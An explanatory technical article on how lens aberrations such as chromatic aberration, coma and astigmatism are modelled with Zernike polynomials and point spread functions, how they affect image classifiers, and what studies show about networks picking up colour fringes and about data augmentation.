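# How lens artefacts missing from training data affect image classifiers, and how data augmentation helps

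## How a lens alters an image, and what a classifier learns from images

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "daisy" or "stop sign". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic on pixel values. Training on many labelled photographs sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. But no camera records a scene exactly. Its lens spreads each point of light into a small patch and bends blue light more strongly than red, and the electronics behind the lens leave marks of their own. An optical artefact is a change that the lens or camera makes to the image. A familiar example is the coloured fringes of chromatic aberration, often visible where a dark branch crosses a bright sky.

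People mostly ignore these fringes. A classifier trained on photographs with few of them may do well on similar photographs but be less accurate on photographs taken with a different lens.

In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) attribute lens imperfections in car cameras to cost pressure and production tolerances in mass production, and to heat and ageing afterwards. They simulated a five-element lens with the properties of a car camera's and moved its second element sideways by 10 micrometres, a fraction of the width of a hair. Three quarters of the way to the edge of the field, this increased astigmatism and coma, two kinds of blur explained below.

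### Training and testing a classifier

A developer starts with a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection, has 1,000 categories. A typical network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel (about 150,000 numbers), and outputs a score for every category. A loss function measures the gap between those scores and the correct label as a single number. The training program calculates how that number would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with the next batch of images. It goes through the whole collection many times.

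An image classifier learns to recognise flowers without hand-written rules about petals. Training adjusts the network's weights to use whatever regularities in the pixel values separate the categories in the training pictures, which can be outlines, textures or contrasts of colour. The procedure does not distinguish regularities that come from the flower from those that come from the lens. If every daisy in the collection has crisp white petals against a dark background, the network can come to rely on both the crispness and the whiteness.

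A classifier should be tested on images it wasn't trained on, because a network can memorise its training images. When Müller and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, they set aside 5% of the training images for validation so that the images used in their benchmark stayed unseen. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Müller and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 76.9% for a ResNet50, a widely used network of moderate size, on the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images.

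Accuracy on a clean test set predicts accuracy in practice only as far as the test images resemble those the model will be used on. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Lens artefacts cause a fairly simple kind of shift, in which the image changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a photo of a daisy is out of focus. A clean test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set and shares its mix of cameras, so a model can score well on it and still fail on images from another camera. One way to find out is to alter the test images deliberately and measure accuracy again, as benchmarks such as OpticsBench do with simulated lens faults.

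Data augmentation uses the same trick during training. The developer randomly mirrors, crops, blurs or shifts the colours of training pictures and keeps their labels. Ordinary training lowers the average of $L(f(x), y)$, where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, $f$ the network and $L$ the loss. Augmented training lowers the average of $L(f(T(x)), y)$, where $T$ is an alteration drawn at random from a list. The loss now penalises a network whose answer changes when $T$ changes the picture. This gives only a weak guarantee, limited to the alterations on the list, and experiments are needed to find out how the network handles others.

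### From the scene to the stored file

*Foundations of Image Systems Engineering* (Wandell, 2025) divides an image system into optics, sensor, image processing and display. A classifier receives the image before the display stage, and each earlier stage has its own kinds of faults.

A lens should focus light from each point in the scene onto one point on the sensor. Even a flawless lens cannot quite do this, because light spreads out at the edge of the aperture, an effect called diffraction. Real lenses also have aberrations, which are departures from ideal focusing and the main subject here. Reflections between glass surfaces add flare, which appears as haze or ghost images near bright lights. Many lenses also darken the corners of the image and bend straight lines.

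The light next passes through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, because a sensor element measures how much light arrives but not its colour. Each element therefore records only one colour. Fine stripes can then produce false colours, since the red, green and blue elements sample different parts of the pattern. The filters also overlap in the wavelengths they pass, so a fringe in the red light partly shows up in the green values.

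The sensor adds noise, which is most visible in dim scenes. It also saturates above a certain brightness, where every pixel records the same maximum value. Movement during the exposure blurs the image.

Then the image processor, a mix of dedicated circuitry and software, fills in the two missing colours at every pixel (demosaicing), suppresses noise, sharpens edges, adjusts brightness and compresses the file. Demosaicing can leave coloured speckle along edges, noise suppression can remove fine texture, and sharpening can add pale halos. JPEG compression leaves faint square blocks. Many cameras also correct colour fringes at this stage, so the same lens can produce quite different files on two camera bodies.

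When dataset builders shrink large photographs, most lens artefacts disappear. For example, reducing a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 256 narrows a four-pixel colour fringe to a quarter of a pixel. The artefacts remain when a program crops a small object from a large photograph at full resolution. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) gives the example of pedestrians in street scenes, who may be only tens of pixels tall and can therefore be heavily blurred.

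### The kinds of aberration

Glass bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, which causes chromatic aberration. According to physics.info, this takes two forms. In the axial (or longitudinal) form, the distance of the image from the lens varies with colour, and in the lateral (or transverse) form, the size of the image does.

With axial chromatic aberration, green light may focus sharply on the sensor while red and blue focus slightly in front of or behind it and arrive as small discs. This can happen anywhere in the frame, including the centre. Narrowing the aperture reduces the blur, because narrower cones of light make smaller discs.

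With lateral chromatic aberration, each colour can be sharp, but the red image is slightly larger or smaller than the green one. The mismatch is zero at the centre and grows outwards. If the red image is 0.1% too large in a frame 4,000 pixels wide, red and green lie two pixels apart at the left and right edges. Closing the aperture does not help, but software can correct the mismatch by rescaling the colour channels until they line up. Rescaling does not correct axial chromatic aberration.

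Lens makers reduce both forms by combining different kinds of glass. An achromatic lens brings two wavelengths to the same focus and an apochromatic lens brings three, but some error remains at the wavelengths in between.

The other aberrations would occur even in light of a single colour.

Defocus is the simplest lens artefact. It occurs when the sensor sits in front of or behind the plane of sharp focus, so each point in the scene becomes a disc in the image. In a textbook chapter on lens aberrations, Lee calls it the most frequent problem in consumer images. Defocus may not count as an aberration, according to TU Delft's course notes *Wavefield aberrations*, because moving the sensor corrects it.

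Moving the sensor cannot correct spherical aberration. Rays that pass through the outer part of the lens focus closer to the lens than rays near the middle, according to the textbook chapter hosted by Expert TA, so no sensor position brings all the light into focus. A point appears as a bright core with a faint halo.

Coma affects points away from the centre of the picture. According to lecture slides from the University of Technology (2024) in Iraq, each ring-shaped zone of the lens forms its own small ring of light. Because the zones differ in magnification, the rings land beside one another and together form a blur shaped like a comet with a tail.

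Astigmatism also grows away from the centre of the image. A slanting beam meets the lens asymmetrically, so its rays in two perpendicular planes focus at different distances. At either distance, a point appears as a short line, so horizontal edges can be sharp while vertical ones are blurred.

Trefoil gives the image of a point three lobes. Opticians also call it elliptical coma (*Decomposition of the total wave aberration in generalized optical systems*, 2025). A mount that presses on a lens element at three places can cause it. Textbooks also list field curvature, which focuses a flat scene onto a curved surface, and distortion, which displaces points without blurring them. Müller and colleagues treat distortion as a separate question and leave it out of their simulations.

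### The lens as a formula

All these blurs can be calculated in the same way, by treating light as a wave. A perfect lens turns light from a distant point into a spherical wave that converges on a single spot of the sensor. In a real lens, some parts of the wave run ahead of this sphere and others lag behind it. The wavefront error $W$ is the distance by which the wave leads or lags at each point of the exit pupil, the opening through which light appears to leave the lens when seen from the sensor.

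Defocus shows how such an error arises. To focus light at a distance $f$, a lens must delay the wave by an amount that falls off with the square of the distance from the lens centre. For focus at $f+\Delta z$ the required curve is slightly flatter. TU Delft subtracts one from the other and, for small $\Delta z$, arrives at

$$W_{\text{defocus}}(x,y)=\frac{\Delta z}{2f^2}\,(x^2+y^2),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are positions in the pupil and $\Delta z$ is the distance between the sensor and the plane of sharp focus. Take a small car-camera lens with a focal length of 5.8 millimetres and an aperture of f/2, which gives a pupil radius of 1.45 millimetres. If the sensor sits 10 micrometres too far back, the error at the rim of the pupil comes to 0.31 micrometres, or about half a wavelength of green light. An old rule of Lord Rayleigh's puts the limit of tolerable error at a quarter of a wavelength,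 so this lens is already visibly out of focus.

Other errors have more complicated shapes. Opticians write them as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials, named after the Dutch physicist Frits Zernike:

$$W(\rho,\varphi;\lambda)=\lambda\sum_i A_i(\lambda)\,Z_i(\rho,\varphi)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\rho$ is the distance from the centre of the pupil (0 at the centre, 1 at the rim), $\varphi$ is the angle around it, and $Z_i$ is the $i$-th standard shape. The coefficient $A_i$ is the amount of that shape in the error, measured in wavelengths. The shapes are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the pupil, so a fit can determine the amount of coma independently of the amount of astigmatism.

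| Fringe number | Aberration | Shape $Z_i$ | What a point of light becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defocus | $2\rho^2-1$ | A disc |
| 5, 6 | Astigmatism | $\rho^2\cos 2\varphi$, $\rho^2\sin 2\varphi$ | A cross, or a line when defocus is added |
| 7, 8 | Coma | $(3\rho^3-2\rho)\cos\varphi$, $(3\rho^3-2\rho)\sin\varphi$ | A comet |
| 9 | Spherical aberration | $6\rho^4-6\rho^2+1$ | A core with a halo |
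| 10, 11 | Trefoil | $\rho^3\cos 3\varphi$, $\rho^3\sin 3\varphi$ | A three-pointed star |

Where two shapes share a row, one is a rotated copy of the other. The numbers follow the Fringe convention, which Müller and colleagues use. Other conventions exist, so coefficients copied from one program to another may be misread. *Information-guided optimization of image-based sensorless adaptive optics methods* (2025) uses Noll's numbering, in which spherical aberration is number 11 and trefoil is numbers 9 and 10, and it multiplies each shape by a constant (such as $\sqrt{3}$ for defocus).

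The next step turns the wavefront error into a blur. Every point of the pupil sends a small wave towards every point of the sensor. Where these waves arrive in step, they add up to bright light, and where they arrive out of step, they cancel. The Fourier transform is the operation that carries out this addition for all sensor points at once. A sensor responds to energy, which goes with the square of the wave's height, so the last operation is to square the result:

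$$h(u,v;\lambda)=\left|\,\mathcal{F}\left\{C(x,y)\;e^{\,i\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}W(x,y;\lambda)}\right\}\right|^2$$

The function $C$ equals 1 inside the opening of the pupil and 0 outside it. The exponential expresses the lead or lag $W$ as a phase, a fraction of a full turn of the wave. Here $i$ is the imaginary unit, $\mathcal{F}$ is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, and $u$ and $v$ are positions on the sensor. $h$ is the point spread function (PSF), the pattern into which the lens spreads a point of light. If $W$ is zero everywhere, $h$ is the smallest spot that diffraction allows.

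*Wavefronts* (2025), a chapter of Wandell's textbook, gives the formula in this form. Müller and colleagues include an extra distance in the denominator of the exponent, which looks like a mistake because an exponent cannot have units.

It remains to apply the blur to a photograph. A program samples $h$ at the spacing of the pixels and scales the samples so that they add up to 1, which preserves overall brightness. This small grid of weights is the blur kernel. Convolution then replaces every pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbourhood:

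$$g_c(m,n)=\sum_{a,b}k_c(a,b)\,f_c(m-a,\,n-b)$$

In this last formula, $f_c$ is the original picture in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), $k_c$ is the kernel for that channel, and $g_c$ is the blurred picture. The pixel's coordinates are $m$ and $n$, and the offsets within the kernel are $a$ and $b$. Müller and colleagues (2023) used kernels of 25 by 25 weights, one per channel.

The calculation runs once per colour channel, with a different wavelength and different coefficients each time. The baseline lens of Müller and colleagues has a defocus coefficient of 0.33 for red light, 0.11 for green and −0.42 for blue. Red and blue have opposite signs, so they focus on opposite sides of the sensor. Since the shape $2\rho^2-1$ runs from −1 to 1, the defocus error spans twice the coefficient's magnitude: 0.65 wavelengths in red, 0.23 in green and 0.84 in blue. Judged on defocus alone, only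 green stays within Rayleigh's quarter wavelength. This variation of defocus with colour is axial chromatic aberration. Lateral chromatic aberration corresponds to a tilt that varies with colour, because tilting the wavefront moves the spot sideways. OpticsBench omits the tilts, which are Fringe numbers 2 and 3, so none of its corruptions is a pure sideways shift between colours.

The model is simplified in several ways. A real red filter passes a band of wavelengths, but the kernel represents only one. *Differences of Longitudinal Chromatic Aberration (LCA) between Eyes with Intraocular Lenses*, a study of implanted eye lenses, handles this more fully by taking a weighted sum over the wavelengths in the spectrum. A real PSF also changes from the centre of the frame to the corner, so a single convolution is a fair approximation only for a small patch. The PSF changes with the distance of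 the object as well, though for a car camera this stops mattering beyond several metres. The simulations by Müller and colleagues also omit flare, sensor noise, the colour filter mosaic and the image processor.

### A colour fringe in six pixels

A single row of pixels can show how unequal blur makes colour. In a row that crosses an edge from black to white, the red, green and blue values are each 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the lens focuses green and blue perfectly but blurs red slightly, with kernel weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, each new red value is a quarter of the left neighbour's old value, plus half the pixel's own, plus a quarter of the right neighbour's.

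The third pixel was black, and its new red value is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The fourth pixel was white, and its red value drops to 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The other pixels do not change because their neighbours have the same value as they do.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
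| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Appearance | black | black | dark red | pale cyan | white | white |

The third pixel now has some red but no green or blue. The fourth has full green and blue but too little red, which gives it a cyan tint. Neither colour was in the scene. The red values still add up to 3, so the lens has moved a quarter of a unit of red across the edge without removing any light.

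This assumes that the black and the white continue beyond the ends of the row. Software needs some values there. In their main experiments, Müller and colleagues use zeros, which would lower the red value of pixel 6 to 0.75 and tint the border of the picture. They also report results with mirrored borders.

If the lens blurs blue in the same way as red, pixel 3 becomes dark purple, with red, green and blue values of (0.25, 0, 0.25), and pixel 4 becomes pale green, with values of (0.75, 1, 0.75). Axial chromatic aberration usually looks like this when the camera has focused on green.

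Lateral chromatic aberration shifts a colour channel rather than blurring it. If the red channel moves one pixel to the left, its row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and pixel 3 turns pure red. At the far side of the white area, where the row is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the same shift changes the red values to 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the last white pixel turns cyan. A white bar therefore has a red rim on one side and a cyan rim on the other, whereas blur in the red channel would put red on the dark side of both edges.

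### Measuring sharpness: MTF and MTF50

To measure how much a lens blurs, engineers photograph or simulate increasingly fine stripes and calculate how much of the original contrast remains. The modulation transfer function (MTF) gives the remaining contrast as a function of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. It is the magnitude of the Fourier transform of the point spread function (PSF), scaled to 1 for very broad stripes. The finest pattern that pixels can represent alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Its frequency, 0.5 cycles per pixel, is called the Nyquist frequency.

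MTF50 is the frequency at which a lens preserves half the contrast. A higher value means a sharper lens. In an illustration by Müller and colleagues, a high-quality lens has an MTF50 of about 0.25 cycles per pixel and a poor one about 0.06.

For the three-weight kernel of the example the calculation fits on one line:

$$\text{MTF}(f)=0.5+0.5\cos(2\pi f)=\cos^2(\pi f)$$

This equals one half at $f=0.25$, so the red channel has an MTF50 of 0.25 cycles per pixel. As a check, a smooth wave at that frequency has pixel values 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, and the kernel turns them into 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, which halves the swing. At the Nyquist frequency, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes a uniform 0.5. The green channel keeps full contrast at every frequency. So a lens whose worst channel is as sharp as the good lens in the illustration can still tint the pixels next to a strong edge if its other channels are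 sharper.

MTF50 has several limitations. Astigmatism gives different values for horizontal and vertical stripes, so Müller and colleagues compared their 2023 kernels along four directions. The MTF also doesn't measure displacement, because it keeps only the magnitude of the Fourier transform. A red channel shifted by one pixel has a perfect MTF, even though the shift produces strong red and cyan fringes. Measuring the sharpness of each channel separately therefore cannot reveal lateral chromatic aberration. Finally, MTF50 in cycles per pixel depends on image size. Halving the width and height of a blurred photograph roughly doubles its MTF50, up to the limit set by the pixels.

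### Purple fringes and their causes

Photographers call almost any purple edge "purple fringing", and researchers disagree about what it is. *DCA-LUT* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing purple fringing with software, attributes it to axial chromatic aberration and describes fringe pixels as having red and blue values well above green. *Fast Two-step Blind Optical Aberration Correction* (2022) uses the term for chromatic aberration combined with saturation.

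Saturation makes a large difference to the six pixels. Suppose the white side is ten times brighter than the sensor can record. Red light then arrives as 0, 0, 2.5, 7.5, 10, 10, and the sensor, which stops at 1, records 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. It records green and blue as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third pixel has changed from dim red to the strongest red the file can hold, and the cyan tint on the bright side has disappeared. If the lens also blurs blue, the third pixel becomes bright magenta. Even a kernel weight of 0.02, too faint to matter at normal exposure, would raise a black pixel to 0.2. A lens that shows no visible fringes indoors can therefore produce vivid ones around branches against an overexposed sky.

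Some coloured fringes are not caused by the main lens. The microscopic lenses over a sensor's elements can produce fringes because these lenses focus green better than red or blue. Demosaicing can colour a highlight that covers only one or two elements. Flare can also cause coloured fringes, as can a sensor whose colour channels saturate at different brightnesses.

Boris FX's *Chromatic Aberration*, the manual page for a correction filter, lists four signs of true chromatic aberration. Fringing is strongest in the corners and absent at the centre. It appears at lower-contrast edges as well as around overexposed areas. Opposite sides of an object have complementary colours, such as red and cyan. The fringes in every corner point outwards from the centre in the same way. These are good signs of lateral chromatic aberration because it is a difference in image size between colours, but they are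 too strict as a test for chromatic aberration in general. The axial form would fail three of the four because it appears at the centre, has no outward direction, and puts the same colour on all sides of a bright object. Better checks for it are closing the aperture, which should shrink the fringe, and comparing objects at different distances, since the fringe often changes from purple in front of the plane of focus to green behind it.

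Purple fringes are harder to detect automatically, because a program that looks for strong edges where red and blue exceed green can mistake purple objects for fringes and miss some real ones, as Lu and colleagues report. They create their own training images without a lens model. Their program finds strong edges in clean video frames, picks some at random and blends in a preset purple of varying width and intensity. The result may look right, but the fringe's colour and width come from the program's settings, whereas the wavefront calculation would derive both from the lens.

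## When an artefact counts as absent from the training data

A classifier that fails on photographs with colour fringes may have been trained on photographs without any. "Absent from the training data" can mean four things. In the table, $s$ is the strength of the artefact in an image the classifier is used on, $a$ is its strength in a training image, and $y$ is the class of that training image.

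| How the artefact is absent | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It never occurs | $P(a>0)=0$ | All training images come from one well-corrected microscope |
| It occurs rarely | $0<P(a\ge s)\ll 1$ | One photograph in a thousand comes from a lens this poor |
| It occurs more weakly | $P(a>0)$ is large, $P(a\ge s)=0$ | Most photographs have fringes, but resizing has narrowed them |
| It occurs mainly with some classes or image positions | $P(a\mid y)$ depends on $y$, or $a$ on position | Bird photographs come from long lenses with strong fringes, kitchen photographs from phones that remove them |

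An artefact can be absent from the training data in different ways, which lead to different failures. If it never occurs, nothing in training corrects how the network handles it, and the result depends on whatever else the network has learned. If it occurs in one image out of a thousand, those images carry about a thousandth of the weight in the average loss that training minimises, so misclassifying them raises that average only slightly. If it occurs only weakly, the network has to extrapolate to stronger cases. If it occurs mainly in photographs of birds, the network can come to treat it as evidence for "bird", which helps with those photographs but can cause errors when a poor lens produces the same artefact in a photograph of a kitchen. Collecting more photographs from the same sources would help with rarity, but it would leave the link between the artefact and birds as strong as before.

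Web photographs come from so many cameras that a collection of them usually includes some examples of any ordinary lens fault. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. That benchmark adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation images. They easily found similar images and concluded that blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on such data. They did not look for colour fringes. Researchers had come across evidence on those by accident ten years earlier.

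### Networks that located patches by their colour fringes

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without labels. They cut two neighbouring patches, each 96 pixels square, from an ImageNet photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. They reasoned that a network must learn something about cats to place a cat's ear relative to its nose. To keep the network from inferring the position from lines that ran from one patch into the other, they left a gap of about 48 pixels between the patches and randomly moved each patch by up to 7 pixels.

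The network could work out the relative position of two patches without recognising what they showed. When the researchers looked up which patches it treated as similar, some matches came from the same part of the frame regardless of their content. The cause was lateral chromatic aberration. In some cameras the green image is slightly smaller than the red and blue ones, so edges have green on one side and magenta on the other. The direction of this separation shows where a patch lay relative to the centre of the lens, and locating both patches this way gives their relative position.

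To test this, Doersch and colleagues trained a second network to output the coordinates of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was modest. On the best 10% of images, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After the researchers removed green–magenta differences from the patches, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. Selecting the best 10% lowers both errors, so the rise from 0.255 to 0.321 is better evidence that the network used these colour differences than the gap between 0.255 and 0.371. Other clues to position, such as sky at the top of the frame, may also have helped.

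They removed the differences with a projection. With $a=[-1,\,2,\,-1]$ as the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue values, they multiplied every pixel by

$$B=I-\frac{a^{\top}a}{a\,a^{\top}},$$

which subtracts the part of a colour that lies along $a$. Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes the lighter grey (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). Pure red, however, becomes (0.83, 0.33, −0.17), which is still strongly coloured. The projection therefore suits lenses whose green image differs in size from the other two, and it would leave much of a red and cyan fringe in place.

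The researchers' other remedy, colour dropping, replaces two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint random noise, so the network can't compare channels. The two remedies performed about equally well when the researchers reused the network for object detection.

In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) tried to use the same clue to detect cropped photographs. They collected about 700,000 photographs from Flickr, cropped half of them at random, and trained a model with two parts. One part received 16 high-resolution patches of 96 by 96 pixels and assigned each to one of 16 cells of the frame. The other received the whole picture as a thumbnail of 224 by 149 pixels.

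The patch network chose the right cell for about 21% of patches, compared with 6% by chance. It did best on patches with many edges and worst on smooth or blurry ones. Its accuracy fell to 15% on greyscale images, though some of that drop may have occurred because they were unlike anything in training. Since 15% is still more than twice chance, colour fringes were only one of the clues.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick ran a more direct test that changed only the colour fringes. In 3,500 test photographs, they shrank or enlarged the green channel slightly about the centre before cropping, as a lens with more lateral chromatic aberration would. Shrinking green improved the patch network's accuracy considerably, until the pictures became unrealistic. Rescaling red or blue had the opposite effect, which suggests that green is most often the smaller image in Flickr photographs. The thumbnail network's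 results did not change. This is good evidence that the patch network relied on the displacement between colours, and that the displacement was too small to matter in a thumbnail.

### Removing the clue made little difference to accuracy

A network trained with colour dropping never receives two colour channels together, so it cannot learn colour patterns. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (Mundhenk, Ho and Chen, 2017) proposed chroma blurring instead. This method converts each picture into one lightness channel and two colour channels, averages the colour channels over squares of 13 by 13 pixels, and leaves the lightness channel unchanged. A fringe one pixel wide then spreads over 13 pixels and keeps about a thirteenth of its strength. People hardly notice the change, because human vision resolves fine detail much better in lightness than in colour.

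They trained networks on a patch-arrangement task and then retrained them to classify bird species and car models. Compared with a baseline that used colour dropping, chroma blurring raised the average accuracy by 1.45 percentage points. But most of this came from giving up colour dropping, as the appendix makes clear:

| Treatment of colour | Accuracy with few other changes | Accuracy with nearly all their other changes |
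|---|---|---|
| None | 72.62% | 75.96% |
| Colour dropping | 71.03% | 74.33% |
| Chroma blurring | 73.06% | 76.00% |

Chroma blurring added 0.44 points when used alone, but only 0.04 points, too little to be meaningful, once the other improvements were in place. Mundhenk and colleagues suspect that one of those improvements had already made colour fringes a weaker clue to position. They turned some pictures upside down and trained the network to detect this, so the same fringe could come from the upper left of an upright picture or the lower right of an inverted one. The network still formed filters sensitive to green–magenta fringes in its first layer, and only chroma blurring got rid of them. A network with such filters can evidently classify birds and cars about as well as one without them.

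These papers are early work on self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. They show that ordinary photographs in ImageNet and on Flickr contain chromatic aberration and that a network can detect it. Chromatic aberration is therefore not strictly absent from the training data of a classifier trained on ImageNet.

These results don't show that an ordinary classifier relies on fringes, or that it loses accuracy when fringes get stronger. The networks tested had to output a position, and fringes carry information about position. The label "daisy" is the same wherever the daisy appears in the lens's field of view, so supervised training does much less to encourage a classifier to use fringes. Van Hoorick and Vondrick compared the first-layer filters of their patch network with those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and found the patch network clearly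 more sensitive to green–magenta alternation. This is consistent with the argument, although a visual comparison of one layer is weak evidence about later layers.

### When the camera goes with the class

Supervised training would teach a classifier to attend to lens faults if the faults correlated with the labels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied this effect for other marks that cameras and software leave on images. They tested 47 encoders, which are networks that summarise an image as a list of numbers. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some on images alone, and some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, on images with captions.

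A simple linear classifier could use many encoders' outputs to predict the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. It could also predict the camera's manufacturer well above chance, even when the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture to hide the subject. The encoders trained with captions kept the most of this information, but several supervised ones, mainly ConvNeXt models, also kept a lot.

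The researchers next tested whether this affects recognition. They gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbours among the encoder's outputs and varied how the images were processed. When all training images had one JPEG quality and the test image had another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when the qualities matched. The effects were larger when processing correlated with class. For some encoders, accuracy fell sharply when the test image had the same JPEG quality as the wrong classes but not its own, while sharing its own class's quality improved accuracy.

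This arrangement is extreme because it requires a separate training set for every test image, and Ramos and colleagues present it as a corner case. They also compared real cameras, using 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one from a recent smartphone and one from an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find the other photograph of that scene in a collection. One encoder found it almost every time when the distractors came from the other type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

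The two types of camera differ in noise, sharpening and compression as well as in optics, and the experiments did not isolate chromatic aberration. They still make it plausible that a colour fringe matters less when it appears in all classes than when it appears in only a few. The encoders trained on images alone were the least affected, and Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the heavy alterations applied to the images during training. When they trained a captioning-type encoder with and without such alterations, the alterations reduced the traces.

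### What resizing does to a fringe

Even a dataset full of fringed photographs may contain only weak fringes by the time the network receives them. Lateral chromatic aberration displaces a colour by

$$d=\varepsilon\,r,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the relative difference in magnification and $r$ is the distance from the optical centre in pixels. The earlier example of a 0.1% difference ($\varepsilon=0.001$) gave 2 pixels at the side edges of a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, though real lenses vary widely.

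Resizing shrinks $d$ and $r$ together:

| Image that the network receives | Displacement at the side edge |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph, 4,000 pixels wide | 2 pixels |
| Whole photograph resized to 1,024 pixels | 0.51 pixels |
| Whole photograph resized to 224 pixels | 0.11 pixels |
| 224-pixel crop from the edge at native resolution | 1.8 to 2 pixels |

The bottom two rows describe the same lens and the same number of pixels. A developer might train on whole web photographs resized to 224 pixels, then use the classifier on small objects cut from full-resolution frames. The fringes would then be about 18 times wider in use than in training, even with the same camera. The pattern also changes, because the displacement points outwards in every direction across the whole photograph but is almost the same throughout a small crop near the edge.

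At a perfectly sharp edge between black and white, a displacement of 0.11 pixels can change one colour value by 11% of the full range, or about 29 levels out of 255. Real edges are softer and have less contrast, so the usual change is smaller. Doersch and colleagues had resized their photographs to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels, which for a 4:3 picture means a width of roughly 450 to 775 pixels. A lens with the 0.1% difference would displace a colour by less than 0.4 pixels at the edge of such a picture. Their network still detected fringes in some of the photographs, perhaps because those came from worse lenses. Resizing weakens the artefact without necessarily removing it, so how much remains in a given dataset has to be measured.

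### Measuring fringes in a dataset

Besides searching, Li and colleagues used two methods to judge how far a test set lies from the training data. The first was difficulty. If models do well on ImageNet-C and badly on a new set of distortions, the new set is probably less familiar. But a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the object, and they had chosen strengths at which people or a standard model drop to guessing. The second was the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's outputs on the two collections. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own artificial distortions. Because this distance describes a whole collection, including its subjects and style, it cannot be used to tell whether 1% of the training images have fringes or none do.

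Work on drawings offers a better way to support a claim of absence. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP recognises sketches and paintings because it generalises from photographs or because its training data include them. They hand-labelled 19,000 random images from a version of LAION without near-duplicates and trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings and other renditions. They set each threshold so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a category belonged there. This misses many images, so the resulting counts are cautious minimums. At least 7.9% of the LAION images, about 16 million, were renditions. At least 0.4% of the training images in ImageNet, which is often treated as purely photographic, were also renditions.

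The researchers then retrained CLIP on only the 57 million images classified as photographs, and the new model did noticeably worse on renditions. The retraining matters as much as the count because it connects missing a kind of image in training to a loss of accuracy. A comparable study of lenses would remove photographs with fringes above a certain width, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained on the same number of unfiltered photographs.

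For lateral chromatic aberration, the width is fairly easy to estimate. A program finds strong edges, measures how far red and blue must shift to line up with green, and plots this shift against distance from the optical centre. The slope is $\varepsilon$. Since many web photographs are crops, the program must also estimate the position of the optical centre. It should run on the images as the network receives them, after any resizing, and report the spread of widths for each class as well as the overall average, because the average alone would hide a link between fringes and a class such as birds.

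A learned detector can look for fringes without assuming that they form a pattern around a centre. *ViT-SpSH* (Bernacki and Scherer, 2026) describes a detector that combines two kinds of input. The first is a summary of the scene from a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into squares and relates them to one another. The second is the absolute difference between each pair of colour values (red, green and blue) at every pixel. Further layers merge the two and give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means strong aberration. The detector correctly sorted 96% of about 800 real photographs, half of them with evident fringes, compared with 90% for the best of three older designs.

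The map is less well tested than the sorting. Each photograph is labelled only "aberration" or "no aberration", and Bernacki and Scherer report no score for whether the map marks the right pixels. They show two example heatmaps, which can't support their claim of sub-pixel precision. They also don't describe any separation between training and test photographs. The pictures come from a dataset for identifying cameras, so if a few cameras supplied most of the photographs with fringing, a network could score well by recognising those cameras.

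False alarms also make it hard to tell whether a rare artefact is present at all. The detector flagged 96% of the photographs with fringes and 3% of those without. In a collection of 100,000 photographs of which 1% have visible fringes, it would flag 960 correctly and 2,970 wrongly, so about three out of four flagged photographs would be false alarms. Subtracting the expected false alarms is unreliable because the 3% rate was estimated from some 400 clean photographs and could plausibly be anything from 2% to 5%. At 4%, false alarms alone would account for every flagged photograph. To tell "rare" from "never", a developer would need to check the flagged photographs and a random sample of the others by hand.

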